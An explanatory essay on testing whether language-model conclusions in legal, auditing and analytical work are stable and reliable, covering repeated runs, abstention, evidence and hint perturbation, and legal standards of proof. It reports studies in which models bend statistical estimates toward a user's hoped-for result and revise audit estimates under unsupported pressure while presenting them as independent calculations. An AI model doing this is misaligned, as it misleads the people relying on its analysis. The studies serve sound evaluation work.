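Agreement between runs is often a useful sign that an answer is correct. A technique called self-consistency has a model solve a problem several times and takes the most common answer, which often improves accuracy. It works best when there are many possible wrong answers. Correct solutions to an arithmetic problem all end in the same number, while mistaken ones may end in several different numbers. On a yes-or-no question, every mistaken run gives the same wrong answer, so agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

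*When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agreement predicts accuracy. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were given 130 prompts: 50 school maths problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 instructions with a strict requirement, such as listing three colours in a particular format. Each model answered each prompt five times at a temperature of 0.7, and the majority answer counted as its conclusion.

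| Agreement among the five answers | Cases | Majority answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 421 | 9.5% |
| At least one differs | 99 | 61.6% |

The models were right on 80.6% of all cases and on 90.5% of those where all five answers agreed. The answers agreed on 91% of the cases the models got right and 40% of those they got wrong. Agreement was therefore informative, but much less so than agreement among independent witnesses would be. If five independent witnesses had the same average accuracy on yes-or-no questions, fewer than one in a thousand of their unanimous verdicts would be wrong, compared with nearly one in ten here.

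#### Abstaining when answers disagree

A program can use disagreement to decide when to abstain. Arana and colleagues measure it with entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

where *p* is the share of runs that give each answer. Five matching answers have an entropy of 0, a four-to-one split has an entropy of 0.50 and a three-to-two split has an entropy of 0.67. The program abstains when the entropy is above a chosen limit.

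With any entropy limit up to 0.5, coverage was 81.0% and accuracy was 90.5%. The results were identical because no split of five answers has an entropy between 0 and 0.50, so all these limits accept only unanimous answers. Arana and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the method is insensitive to the choice of limit, but raising the limit to 0.6 lets in four-to-one splits, which increased coverage to 94.2% and cut accuracy to 84.2%. Those totals imply that the majority was right in fewer than half of the added cases.

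#### Errors that every run repeats

The models gave the same wrong answer all five times in 40 of their 101 errors. No measure of disagreement can detect these cases.

The overall figures also make the method look more useful than it is, because it did far better on the strict instructions than on the other tasks. For those instructions, a program checked whether each reply met the requirement and recorded the result as the "answer". Anyone with such a program could tell which replies had failed without comparing them.

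Arana and colleagues report how often a wrong conclusion shows more disagreement than a right one, counting ties as half, so chance would give 0.5. The score was 0.963 for the strict instructions, but only 0.680 for maths and 0.656 for multiple choice. A score of 0.963 is possible only if at most two of the 30 errors on the strict instructions were unanimous. At least 38 of the 71 errors on the other two tasks must therefore have been unanimous, so checking for disagreement missed more than half of them.

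The researchers also had the models redo the unstable cases with step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose to 92.3%, leaving 40 errors. This equals the number of unanimous errors, which the procedure never rechecked. When the models redid every case this way, they got all of them right. A perfect score from models of this kind is surprising and needs replication, but it suggests that changing the method can expose mistakes that repetition doesn't.

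### The same verdict for different reasons

Even a correct conclusion may rest on reasons that change from run to run. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four models judge 320 machine-written performance reviews and career statements against lists of yes-or-no criteria. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Llama 3.1 405B and a small version of DeepSeek R1. Each judged every document 90 times at temperature zero, giving a verdict and a justification for each criterion.

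On average, more than 99% of verdicts agreed. Shergadwala then used a program to group the justifications by the number, quotation or claim they relied on. The table shows the average share of runs in the largest group for some of the criteria.

| Criterion | Runs with the most common justification |
|---|---|
| Review has at most 200 words | 19% |
| Career statement is within its word limit | 30% |
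| Career statement is action-oriented | 35% |
| Review avoids corporate jargon | 76% |
| Review includes at least two project examples | 96% |
| Review uses a required phrase about areas for growth | 99% |

A judge checking a review against the word limit might count 185 words in one run and 192 in the next, and pass the review both times. At least one count must be wrong, but the verdict can still be right because the errors are small compared with the distance from the limit. A similar miscount could pass a 203-word review that should fail. An auditor who sees only stable verdicts would not know that the counting is unreliable.

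Justifications that differ between runs are less worrying when the conclusion is about style. A judge that cites "transform" in one run and "lead" in another as evidence of action-oriented writing could be right both times. The method can't distinguish this case from one in which the judge invented its evidence.

Shergadwala suggests that the judges make up evidence to support a verdict of compliance. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it did not measure whether the verdicts were accurate, but it does show that testers need to check the stability of reasons separately.

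Shergadwala recommends checking word counts, file formats and exact phrases with ordinary code instead of a model. In the invoice case, a program could check whether each amount falls below the signature limit, and the model would only have to interpret the pattern.

### Changing the evidence

A conclusion can also be stable because the model isn't using the evidence. A model that refers every supplier with a foreign bank account will refer such a supplier in every run, whatever else is in the file. To detect this, the tester changes evidence that should affect the conclusion and checks whether the conclusion changes.

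In the invoice case, the tester could remove the change of bank details or add a letter in which the supplier's bank confirms the new account. Either change should lower the support for fraud. The tester should write down the expected direction before running the test, since it is easy to find a reason for almost any result afterwards. Recording the support as well as the conclusion also helps. If the support falls from 0.90 to 0.75 at a threshold of 0.70, the model has responded to the evidence, even though it still correctly refers the invoice.

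Dixon's exact probabilities made it possible to check the direction and size of such responses. The table compares changes that should affect the estimate with changes that should not. The shift is the largest change in the probability the model gave to any set of answers, averaged over the scenarios.

| Change to the prompt | Should the estimate move? | Result | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
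| Same information, reworded | no | stayed within a set margin | 93.8% | 100% |
| Evidence placed before the definitions | no | stayed within a set margin | 70.8% | 81.3% |
| Irrelevant administrative sentence added | no | average shift | 0.047 | 0.072 |
| One item of evidence contradicted | yes | average shift | 0.174 | 0.258 |
| One item of evidence contradicted | yes | moved in the right direction | 95.8% | 100% |

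Contradictory evidence shifted the probabilities more than three times as far as an irrelevant sentence did, and nearly always in the right direction. But the order of the prompt also affected them, although it carried no information about the case. Dixon would have missed this effect by repeating only one version of the prompt.

Removing evidence also increased the error by 0.173 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.200 for GPT-4o-mini. The average error with full evidence was about 0.04. The increase shows that the models had been using the removed evidence, but it doesn't show that they adjusted well to losing it, because Dixon still compared their estimates with the correct answer for the full evidence. An ideal analyst who lost the same evidence would also move away from that answer.

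The tests used only 24 scenarios for rewording, reordering and removal, and 12 for the other changes. Dixon also chose the contradiction that would change the correct answer most, so the model might respond less to subtler changes. A model can also move in the right direction from the wrong starting point. If it gives the bank details twice the weight they deserve, removing them will still lower its support for fraud.

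### Hinting at the desired result

A model may respond to evidence and also to what it thinks the user wants. An evidence test would not reveal the second influence, so the tester also needs to add a hint about the desired result while keeping the evidence the same. The combination of results helps explain where a stable conclusion comes from:

| When the evidence changes | When a hint is added | Likely explanation |
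|---|---|---|
| conclusion changes as expected | conclusion stays the same | the model relies on the evidence |
| conclusion changes as expected | conclusion follows the hint | the model relies on both |
| conclusion stays the same | conclusion stays the same | the model has a fixed habit, or the changes were too small |
| conclusion stays the same | conclusion follows the hint | the model mainly follows the user |

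Allen and Peterson used simulated data with a known answer to test the effect of hints. The data covered five years of prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. The merger raised prices by 7% to 10% in three of six departments and had no effect in the other three. The average increase was about 4.2% by the end of the period. Because prices rose gradually, a sound but simple analysis of the whole period gives an increase of about 2%.

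Fourteen models analysed the data by writing and running their own code. In the neutral prompt, the user wanted "to determine whether hospitals raise prices post merger". In the two slanted prompts, the user wanted "to show" that hospitals raise prices in one and that they do not in the other. Each model received each prompt 30 times, except the four Gemini models, which received each one 15 times because of the cost. The researchers then repeated the experiment with the same data relabelled as shop revenue, which brought the total to 2,160 replies.

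The models that were most accurate with the neutral prompt often shifted the most when the prompt was slanted. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all estimated a much smaller price rise when the user wanted to show that there was none. The opposite hint generally raised the estimates of the most accurate models. The shop data showed the same overall pattern. Newer models also tended to be both more accurate and more easily swayed, so accuracy on neutral questions is a poor guide to how a model will respond to a hint.

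The hints affected the choice of method as well as the result. Models most often controlled for permanent differences between hospitals when the prompt was neutral. Few analyses allowed for a gradual rise in prices, and those that did came disproportionately from leading models given the prompt to show an increase. Allowing for a gradual rise is good practice with these data, but it produces a larger estimate. Someone reading only one of these analyses might see a defensible choice and have no reason to suspect that the hint had influenced it.

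#### How to read the trade-off

Allen and Peterson measure the effect of the hint against price rises as a share of the neutral estimate:

(neutral estimate − slanted estimate) / neutral estimate

A model scores 0.75 if its estimate falls from 2.0% to 0.5%, and 0 if its estimate doesn't change. If a model already finds almost no effect with the neutral prompt, its estimate has little room to fall, and dividing by a number close to zero makes its score erratic. This could account for some of the apparent trade-off between accuracy and resistance to hints, but not for the shifts in the leading models, whose estimates moved away from a known correct answer.

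The hints may also have been relevant, because a user who wants "to show" something may be asking for the best case for it, as a client might ask a lawyer. Allen and Peterson argue that a helpful assistant could adapt its presentation to that aim but should not change its estimates. A milder hint would avoid the ambiguity. For the invoices, the tester could add "We have worked with this supplier for years and hope to continue", which states a wish without asking the model to argue for anything.

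Repeating a slanted prompt would not reveal the problem, because the hint pushes every run in the same direction. The accounts department should run the request in three versions: one neutral, one that hints at fraud and one that hints at honesty. If the model refers the invoices in 18 of 20 runs with the neutral version but in only 6 of 20 when the prompt says the department hopes to keep the supplier, the conclusion depends partly on that hint.

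## What the tests can and cannot show about professional judgement

Unlike researchers who simulate data, lawyers and auditors usually don't know the right answer in advance. Two competent lawyers or auditors can draw opposite conclusions from the same file. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme built their 500 legal questions from such disagreements. Each comes from a US federal Court of Appeals decision in which two judges ruled for one party and the third dissented.

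OpenAI's o1 model condensed each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. It also changed the names, because the tested models had almost certainly seen the original decisions in training. The table gives results published in early 2025 from twenty runs per question at temperature 0.

| Model | Questions on which the conclusion changed | Runs that agreed with the court |
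|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

These models date from 2024, so their flip rates are mainly of historical interest. The last column is still useful because it shows that stability had little to do with agreeing with the court. Claude reached the same conclusion in all twenty runs on 447 questions, or 8,940 of its 10,000 runs, but only about 5,290 of the 10,000 agreed with the court. It must therefore have sided with the losing party every time on at least 186 of those 447 questions. One judge in three had also taken the losing side, so these conclusions were not necessarily errors of law.

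The way the researchers prepared the questions may have increased the number of flips. They told o1 to present both sides' arguments with equal strength, although the winner's arguments were probably a little stronger in the real case. The task is also unusually broad. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) points out that it requires a model to account fully for all the issues in a case, rather than answer one focused question of interpretation. A model might flip less often on a narrower question.

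### Later tests on legal work

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also tested o1 on 50 of the questions. It changed its conclusion on 14 (28%), although its temperature was fixed at 1. That is probably fewer than GPT-4o would have changed at temperature 0, so a reasoning model can be more consistent even when its sampling is more random.

Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025), in *The Lawyer That Never Thinks*, asked six older models bar-exam and reasoning questions twelve times each over 30 days, at default settings. Consistency was low. One question was about the probability that a person with a positive test result has a disease. The correct answer was 3%, but GPT-3.5 answered 25% on one attempt and 54% on another.

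More recent models look steadier on narrower legal work. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Jev and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered 30 questions about ten contracts, with four versions of the request given three times each. Jev gave the same answer all twelve times on 24 questions and Gemini did so on 25, but three of Jev's consistent answers and four of Gemini's were wrong.

*Breaking Bureaucracy* (Baratov, van Stein and Verberne, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on deciding whether a contract supports, contradicts or does not mention a given statement. Over 2,091 pairs of contracts and statements, accuracy barely changed between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5. This overall figure could hide changes on individual contracts, and 0.5 is well below the default temperature of 1 that many services use. For most models, the probabilities assigned to the chosen labels did not reliably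 distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so a margin calculated from them would be a poor warning of error.

The choice of model can affect a mark more than the random seed does. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports how consistently three models marked essays from the Thai bar exam at temperature 0. It measures this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Across three seeds, a model's agreement with itself was 0.998 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. Agreement between the three models was only 0.76 to 0.82. The check covered 15 items, so the exact figures are uncertain.

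These studies set different tasks from the split appeals, so they can't show how often current models would change sides on those.

### From a stable conclusion to a reliable one

If a model favours the same party in every run, at every temperature and threshold tested, a law firm can justifiably rely on that conclusion only if three other things are true: the tested thresholds match the standard the profession applies, the tested range covers what a competent practitioner could defend, and the evidence was gathered properly. A tester has to establish all three separately, because the runs would look the same if any of them were false.

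### Standards of proof without an agreed number

The ordinary civil standard of proof in the US, "more likely than not", translates easily into a threshold just above 0.50. "Clear and convincing evidence" and "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard for criminal conviction, have no agreed numerical thresholds.

Some legal scholars treat standards of proof as numerical thresholds. Dale (2022), in *On Rational Jurisprudence*, examines a model by Richard Posner, a US judge known for his economic approach to law. Posner's ideal juror updates a probability of guilt as the evidence comes in and convicts if the final figure is high enough. According to Posner, judges who have to put a number on reasonable doubt generally choose a probability between 0.75 and 0.95.

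That range is wide enough to change a verdict. A juror who put the probability of guilt at 0.85 would convict under some judges' thresholds and acquit under others'. Under the scoring rule for abstention, the range corresponds to a penalty of 3 to 19 points for a wrong conviction.

#### McCullough v. State

In *McCullough v. State* (1983), the Nevada Supreme Court considered a case in which the trial judge had described standards of proof to potential jurors on a scale from zero to ten. He put probable cause, the standard for a preliminary hearing, at about one, the civil standard at just over five, and reasonable doubt at about seven and a half.

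The Supreme Court reversed the convictions. It called reasonable doubt "inherently qualitative" and held that putting a number on it could lower the prosecution's burden and was likely to confuse jurors. It cited an earlier description of the standard as a state of near certitude, which 7.5 out of 10 hardly conveys. Yet the trial judge's figure falls within the range Posner reports from judges, which starts at 0.75.

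The court also worried that jurors might have applied the 75% to each fact separately. If guilt depends on two independent facts, each with a probability of 0.75, the probability that both are true is about 0.56. With three such facts, it is about 0.42. A test that tells a model to "apply a threshold of 0.75" has the same ambiguity, and varying the number won't resolve it.

The ruling also rested on a Nevada statute, *NRS 175.211*, which defines reasonable doubt as the kind that would govern a person's decisions in the weightier affairs of life and forbids judges to give juries any other definition. The trial judge had departed from the statute in his written instructions too. Courts elsewhere may have more freedom, so *McCullough* doesn't prove that courts everywhere would reject numbers.

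Replacing the number with a comparison doesn't avoid the problem. In *Collins v. State* (1995), the Nevada Supreme Court reversed the convictions of a man whose trial judge had described reasonable doubt as a little stronger than the civil standard and almost equal to clear and convincing evidence. A tester who writes such comparisons into a prompt is making a legal decision, even if it seems to be only about wording.

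A reasonable objection to the court's position is that each juror has to choose some threshold, and stating the standard in words may only hide how much those thresholds differ. A test over a range of thresholds could expose the difference, but a court or legislature would still have to decide which part of the range counts as proof.

#### A threshold does not make a good juror

Dale proves that Posner's model excludes hardly anyone. Any juror who would acquit after hearing no testimony, and would convict after hearing some possible testimony, can be described as applying a probability threshold. This includes a juror who convicts whenever at least two witnesses testify, regardless of what they say, because we can assume the juror believes that guilt is very probable if two witnesses appear.

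The same applies to a language model that follows a stated threshold exactly. It may compare its probability for each case correctly with the threshold, but derive those probabilities from something no lawyer would accept. Threshold tests check only the comparison, so someone who knows the field has to judge the probabilities.

The probability of guilt a juror reaches also depends on the probability they start with. Evidence that is nine times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if the defendant is innocent raises a starting probability of 0.50 to 0.90, but one of 0.10 only to 0.50. Posner suggests starting at 0.50. In a case Dale discusses, the Supreme Court of Connecticut rejected such calculations, reasoning that the presumption of innocence might require a starting probability of zero, which no evidence could raise. Dale considers this a misunderstanding, since presuming innocence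 needn't mean ruling out guilt. But as long as lawyers disagree on the starting point, we can't simply compare a model's 0.85 with a legal standard.

#### Other kinds of threshold

Many professional standards deliberately leave room for context. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) explains the legal distinction between rules and standards. A ban on driving above 25 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at excessively high speeds in bad weather is a standard. Turning a standard into a fixed probability makes it easier to test but removes the flexibility it was meant to have.

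Pretrial detention decisions have the same gap. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* notes that the standards vary by jurisdiction and often don't give an explicit probability of future crime that would justify detention.

Auditors' numerical thresholds are amounts of money. An audit team might investigate any difference above $300,000 and treat one of $1.5 million as material to the accounts as a whole. A tester can vary these amounts and check whether the model's response changes in the right direction. The result wouldn't show how sure an auditor has to be that a difference is real.

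### What a competent practitioner could defend

Twenty-nine research teams analysed the same data on referees' red cards. Twenty found that skin colour had a significant effect and nine did not, so two teams picked at random would disagree about 44% of the time. Some of this disagreement comes from the cut-off for statistical significance, since similar estimates can fall on opposite sides of it.

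Any of those teams could have rerun its own program a hundred times and obtained the same result each time, without learning that a third of the teams, or two thirds, had concluded otherwise. Cui and Alexander found that repeated runs of a language model do sometimes switch between different ways of preparing the data, but those variations are not guaranteed to include the ones experts would choose.

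Earlier work with several human teams, which Cui and Alexander cite, traced many of the differences between the teams to decisions about data preparation and analysis that researchers would probably not report in a paper. Temperature is easy to vary because a request to the model has a field for it. There is no field for decisions such as whether to exclude a group of players or how to treat a disputed document, so a test can omit them without anyone noticing.

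Before the first run, a tester could ask several practitioners separately which readings of the case they would be willing to defend, then run the model under each one. If a law firm's partners name four readings and the conclusion holds under all of them, the firm has much better grounds for relying on it than if it had held in a hundred runs under one reading.

#### Comparing models with people

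Measured disagreement among people gives some sense of how much variation to expect, but comparisons with models can easily confuse one judge's consistency with agreement between judges. Yagubyan, for example, compares a model's 86% agreement with itself across repeated verdicts to the 81% agreement between different human raters found in an earlier study. To get a comparable human figure, researchers would need to give the same person the same case twice, far enough apart that the person had forgotten the first answer.

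A fairer comparison measures how far each person's or model's answers are from the average human answer. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) does this for a set of legal questions. A typical individual's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points from the average, compared with 19.7 points for GPT-4.1 and 22.9 points for Claude Opus 4.1.

By this measure the models were about as good as one person. But twenty people lean in different directions, and a colleague's second opinion can catch an odd reading. If an organisation replaces them with one model that leans one way, the model may do so in every file, and running it again would not provide an independent second opinion.

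Human disagreement doesn't excuse variation in a model. *Noise* (2021), a well-known book on professional judgement, treats unwanted variability among people, judges included, as a flaw. Disagreement among experts helps a tester decide how wide a range to test, but it doesn't show that every conclusion within that range is equally sound.

### Whether the evidence was complete

A threshold test keeps the file fixed, so it can't detect that something important is missing. An auditing experiment in Wang's *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) shows how much this can matter. The experiment varied the evidence, but not the temperature or a decision threshold.

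The model played a senior associate auditing a fictional manufacturer. In each of six cases, management had recorded less for future losses, such as unpaid customer bills or warranty claims, than the audit team expected. In one case, management had set aside $850,000 for bad debts, while the team expected $1.9 million to $2.0 million. The model had to estimate the right amount. It received either management's explanation alone or the explanation with three supporting documents: a signed agreement, a schedule of later events and an approval memo.

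The table gives the average first estimates for six of the twelve set-ups, all with reasoning set to low. On this scale, 0 is management's figure and 100 is the middle of the audit team's expectation.

| Model | Explanation alone | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100 | 71 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 90 | 46 |
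| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 | 87 |

When GPT-6 Astra had only the explanation, its 18 estimates barely varied, even at temperature 1. Anyone who repeated the request would have called the conclusion robust, but adding three more documents moved the average estimate most of the way to management's figure.

The tests cannot show which estimates were right. The audit team's expectation only applies the previous year's rates to current data, so Wang uses it as a reference point and measures how much the estimates move instead of how accurate they are. The models also disagreed widely about how much weight the documents deserved, with averages from 30 to 87 in the table, but that spread can't show which model weighed them best.

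Management had supplied the documents, and a real auditor might want to check them with the customers or suppliers concerned. The model could put such checks in its plan but had no tools to carry them out.

#### Movement without new evidence

Auditing standards give no correct figure here, but they specify that an estimate should change in response to new evidence and not a client's unsupported opinion. This makes a test possible without an answer key. After the first estimate, Wang had a challenger call it too high or too low without giving a reason. The challenger was the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague, a reviewer from another firm, or the client's chief financial officer.

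Asking for confirmation barely changed the estimates in ten of the twelve set-ups, but the partner's unsupported opinion changed at least some estimates in all twelve. Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates differed by an average of 51 points on the same scale depending on whether the partner said "too low" or "too high". Estimates from the GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5 moved almost only in the more cautious direction, further from management's figure.

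The client's finance chief had less success. The GPT-6 models, Opus and Sonnet never lowered their estimate at his request, but Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in about a third of trials.

A partner's comments are a legitimate part of an audit, so deferring to the partner is less clearly wrong than deferring to the client. But models that changed their estimate usually recalculated it from the file and seldom mentioned the challenger. To someone who read only the final explanation, the new estimate would look like an independent calculation that agreed with the partner.

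An estimate that never changes isn't necessarily better, because the first estimate may have been wrong. The experiment also covers only one fictional client and one challenge at a time, and no human auditors took the same test.

#### When a model prepares the file

If a model also selects the evidence, some of the variation occurs before the threshold test begins. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports two runs of a model that extracted legal issues from the same court judgments, at temperature zero with a fixed seed. One run found 78 issues and the other found 83, with 63 in common. For the shared issues, the two runs' lists of legal references scored 73% for similarity, where identical lists score 100%. Some mismatches were invented references that a later filter would have removed.

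A tester who saves one of these lists and runs the threshold test on it will not learn that the other run raised twenty different issues. The preparation also has to be repeated from the original documents. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study raises a similar concern because the models received summaries written by o1, while the judges had the full record. The models agreed with one another in 70% to 79% of comparisons, much more often than with the courts. One explanation the researchers offer is that the summaries favoured one side.

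### A defect or a sign of a close case

The expert who reviewed pairs of conflicting legal answers found no unsound analysis in them. All three models were unstable on one question, in which a business challenged a restriction on commercial speech. The outcome depended on whether the restriction was no more extensive than necessary, and the models concluded that it was in some runs but not in others. Three experienced judges could also disagree on this point. On this view, a flip is useful to a lawyer because it shows that the question is open and which point is in dispute.

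The results only partly support the view that flips mainly reflected how close a question was. If that were so, the three models should have flipped on many of the same questions. All three were unstable on 24 questions, compared with an expected 11.5 if their instability had been unrelated. But the correlations between the models' stability were weak, from 0.12 to 0.18, and most of the instability was model-specific.

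The weak correlations may understate the connection. Every question in the set had split a panel of judges, so the questions may have differed little in how close a call each one was. A set that also included easy questions would probably show more overlap. Jev's results also suggest this, since all its changed verdicts in Rao and Callison-Burch's repeated grading lay near the threshold.

The argument for calling instability a defect concerns how people should be treated. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme give the example of a judge whom the Virginia Supreme Court removed from the bench for settling a child custody matter by tossing a coin. The difficulty of the case did not excuse the method. A client whose claim succeeds on Monday and fails on Tuesday, on the same facts, can fairly complain even if both opinions are well written.

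A stable conclusion doesn't mean that a case is easy either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to one conclusion on nearly nine tenths of the questions that had divided the judges. A lawyer who relied only on flips in its conclusion to identify close questions would have missed most of them.

A single conclusion from an unstable set of runs is therefore unsafe to rely on, whatever caused the flips. Counting conclusions can't show whether the case itself is close or the model made an error, so a reviewer has to read some of the opposing replies. They may disagree on a point that practitioners also consider open, as in the commercial speech case, or one of them may have overlooked a clause in the contract.

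### Majority votes in contested cases

If a model favours party 1 in 60% of its runs, a majority vote of eleven runs favours party 1 about 75% of the time. For an organisation that has to treat similar cases alike, this is an improvement over a single run.

The vote amplifies whatever the model already favours. If party 2 has the better case, a single run is right 40% of the time, but the majority of eleven runs is right only 25% of the time. A systematic bias, such as a preference for the party named first, also survives the vote, as Yagubyan warns. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) likewise concludes that the value of consistency depends on how well a model's verdicts match the answer key, on the voting rule and on the penalty for abstaining. The first of these can't be measured in a contested professional case, because there is no answer key.

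The use of voting in appeal courts gives only limited support to voting across repeated runs of a model. All 500 decisions behind the legal questions passed by two votes to one, but three judges can each see what the others missed, while repeated runs share one model's habits. The court also publishes the dissent, so readers learn that the vote was close and why one judge disagreed. A program that prints only the majority conclusion leaves this out.

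Taking a majority vote across runs can also exclude the right answer. Rane recounts an English case of 1864 about a contract for cotton to arrive on a ship called *Peerless*. Two ships had that name, and each party said it had meant a different one. The court found both readings equally reasonable and held that the contract could not be enforced. Suppose a model is asked which ship the contract meant, and its runs split seven to four. The majority vote would select one ship, even though the court refused to enforce the contract because neither reading was more reasonable than the other.

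The most common answer is also not always the one a professional standard calls for. Rane explains that the reasonable person in law differs from the average person, who may occasionally text while driving when a reasonable person would not. A model trained on ordinary writing might reproduce common practice in most runs, and a majority vote across those runs would make that practice look like the standard.

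Voting suits cases where the organisation needs one consistent answer, a mistake does limited harm, and someone can reverse the decision later. In a contested case, the person who decides should see how the votes split and the best reply on each side.

### What a practitioner may properly report

The results support a statement about how one model responded to one file under stated conditions. For the invoices, using the invented counts of a model that flips near the threshold, an accurate report could read:

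We ran the request 20 times at each of four thresholds, over two days, with the same model and settings. The model recommended referral in all 20 runs at a threshold of 0.50, in 13 at 0.70, in 6 at 0.75 and in none at 0.90. At 0.70, the runs that recommended referral gave more weight to the new bank account, and the others to the matching delivery notes. The file contained no confirmation from the supplier's bank. The head of accounts, who chose the thresholds before the test, has reviewed replies from both sides and decided to refer the invoices.

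The report should also include the model version, the sampling settings and the number of runs that failed to give a usable conclusion. If a model selected the documents, the reader needs to know whether anyone repeated that step.

The result of 13 runs out of 20 measures how stable the model's conclusion is and doesn't mean that the probability of fraud is 65%. The practitioner also can't claim that competent colleagues would agree, unless some of them have looked at the case independently.

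A lawyer may report that a model's conclusion held at every threshold up to 0.90, but may not claim that the evidence therefore proves guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The judge or jury decides that, and in Nevada a judge is not allowed to describe the standard to jurors as a number.

A failed test supports a firmer statement than a passed one. If the conclusion changes when only the seed changes, the practitioner can say that a single run was not a sound basis for it. If the conclusion never changes, the practitioner can say only that the test found no dependence on the settings tested. Reporting the number of runs lets readers judge how often the conclusion could change without the test detecting it.

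Wang recommends that auditors keep the whole exchange with the model, including any challenges and any times someone overruled it. A later reviewer could then see whether an estimate changed because a document arrived or because the partner objected. Wang also suggests telling the model to treat an unsupported challenge as a request for evidence, not as a reason to revise its estimate, but has not tested whether this instruction works. Because providers keep updating their models, a firm would have to repeat such tests after each update before relying on the earlier results.
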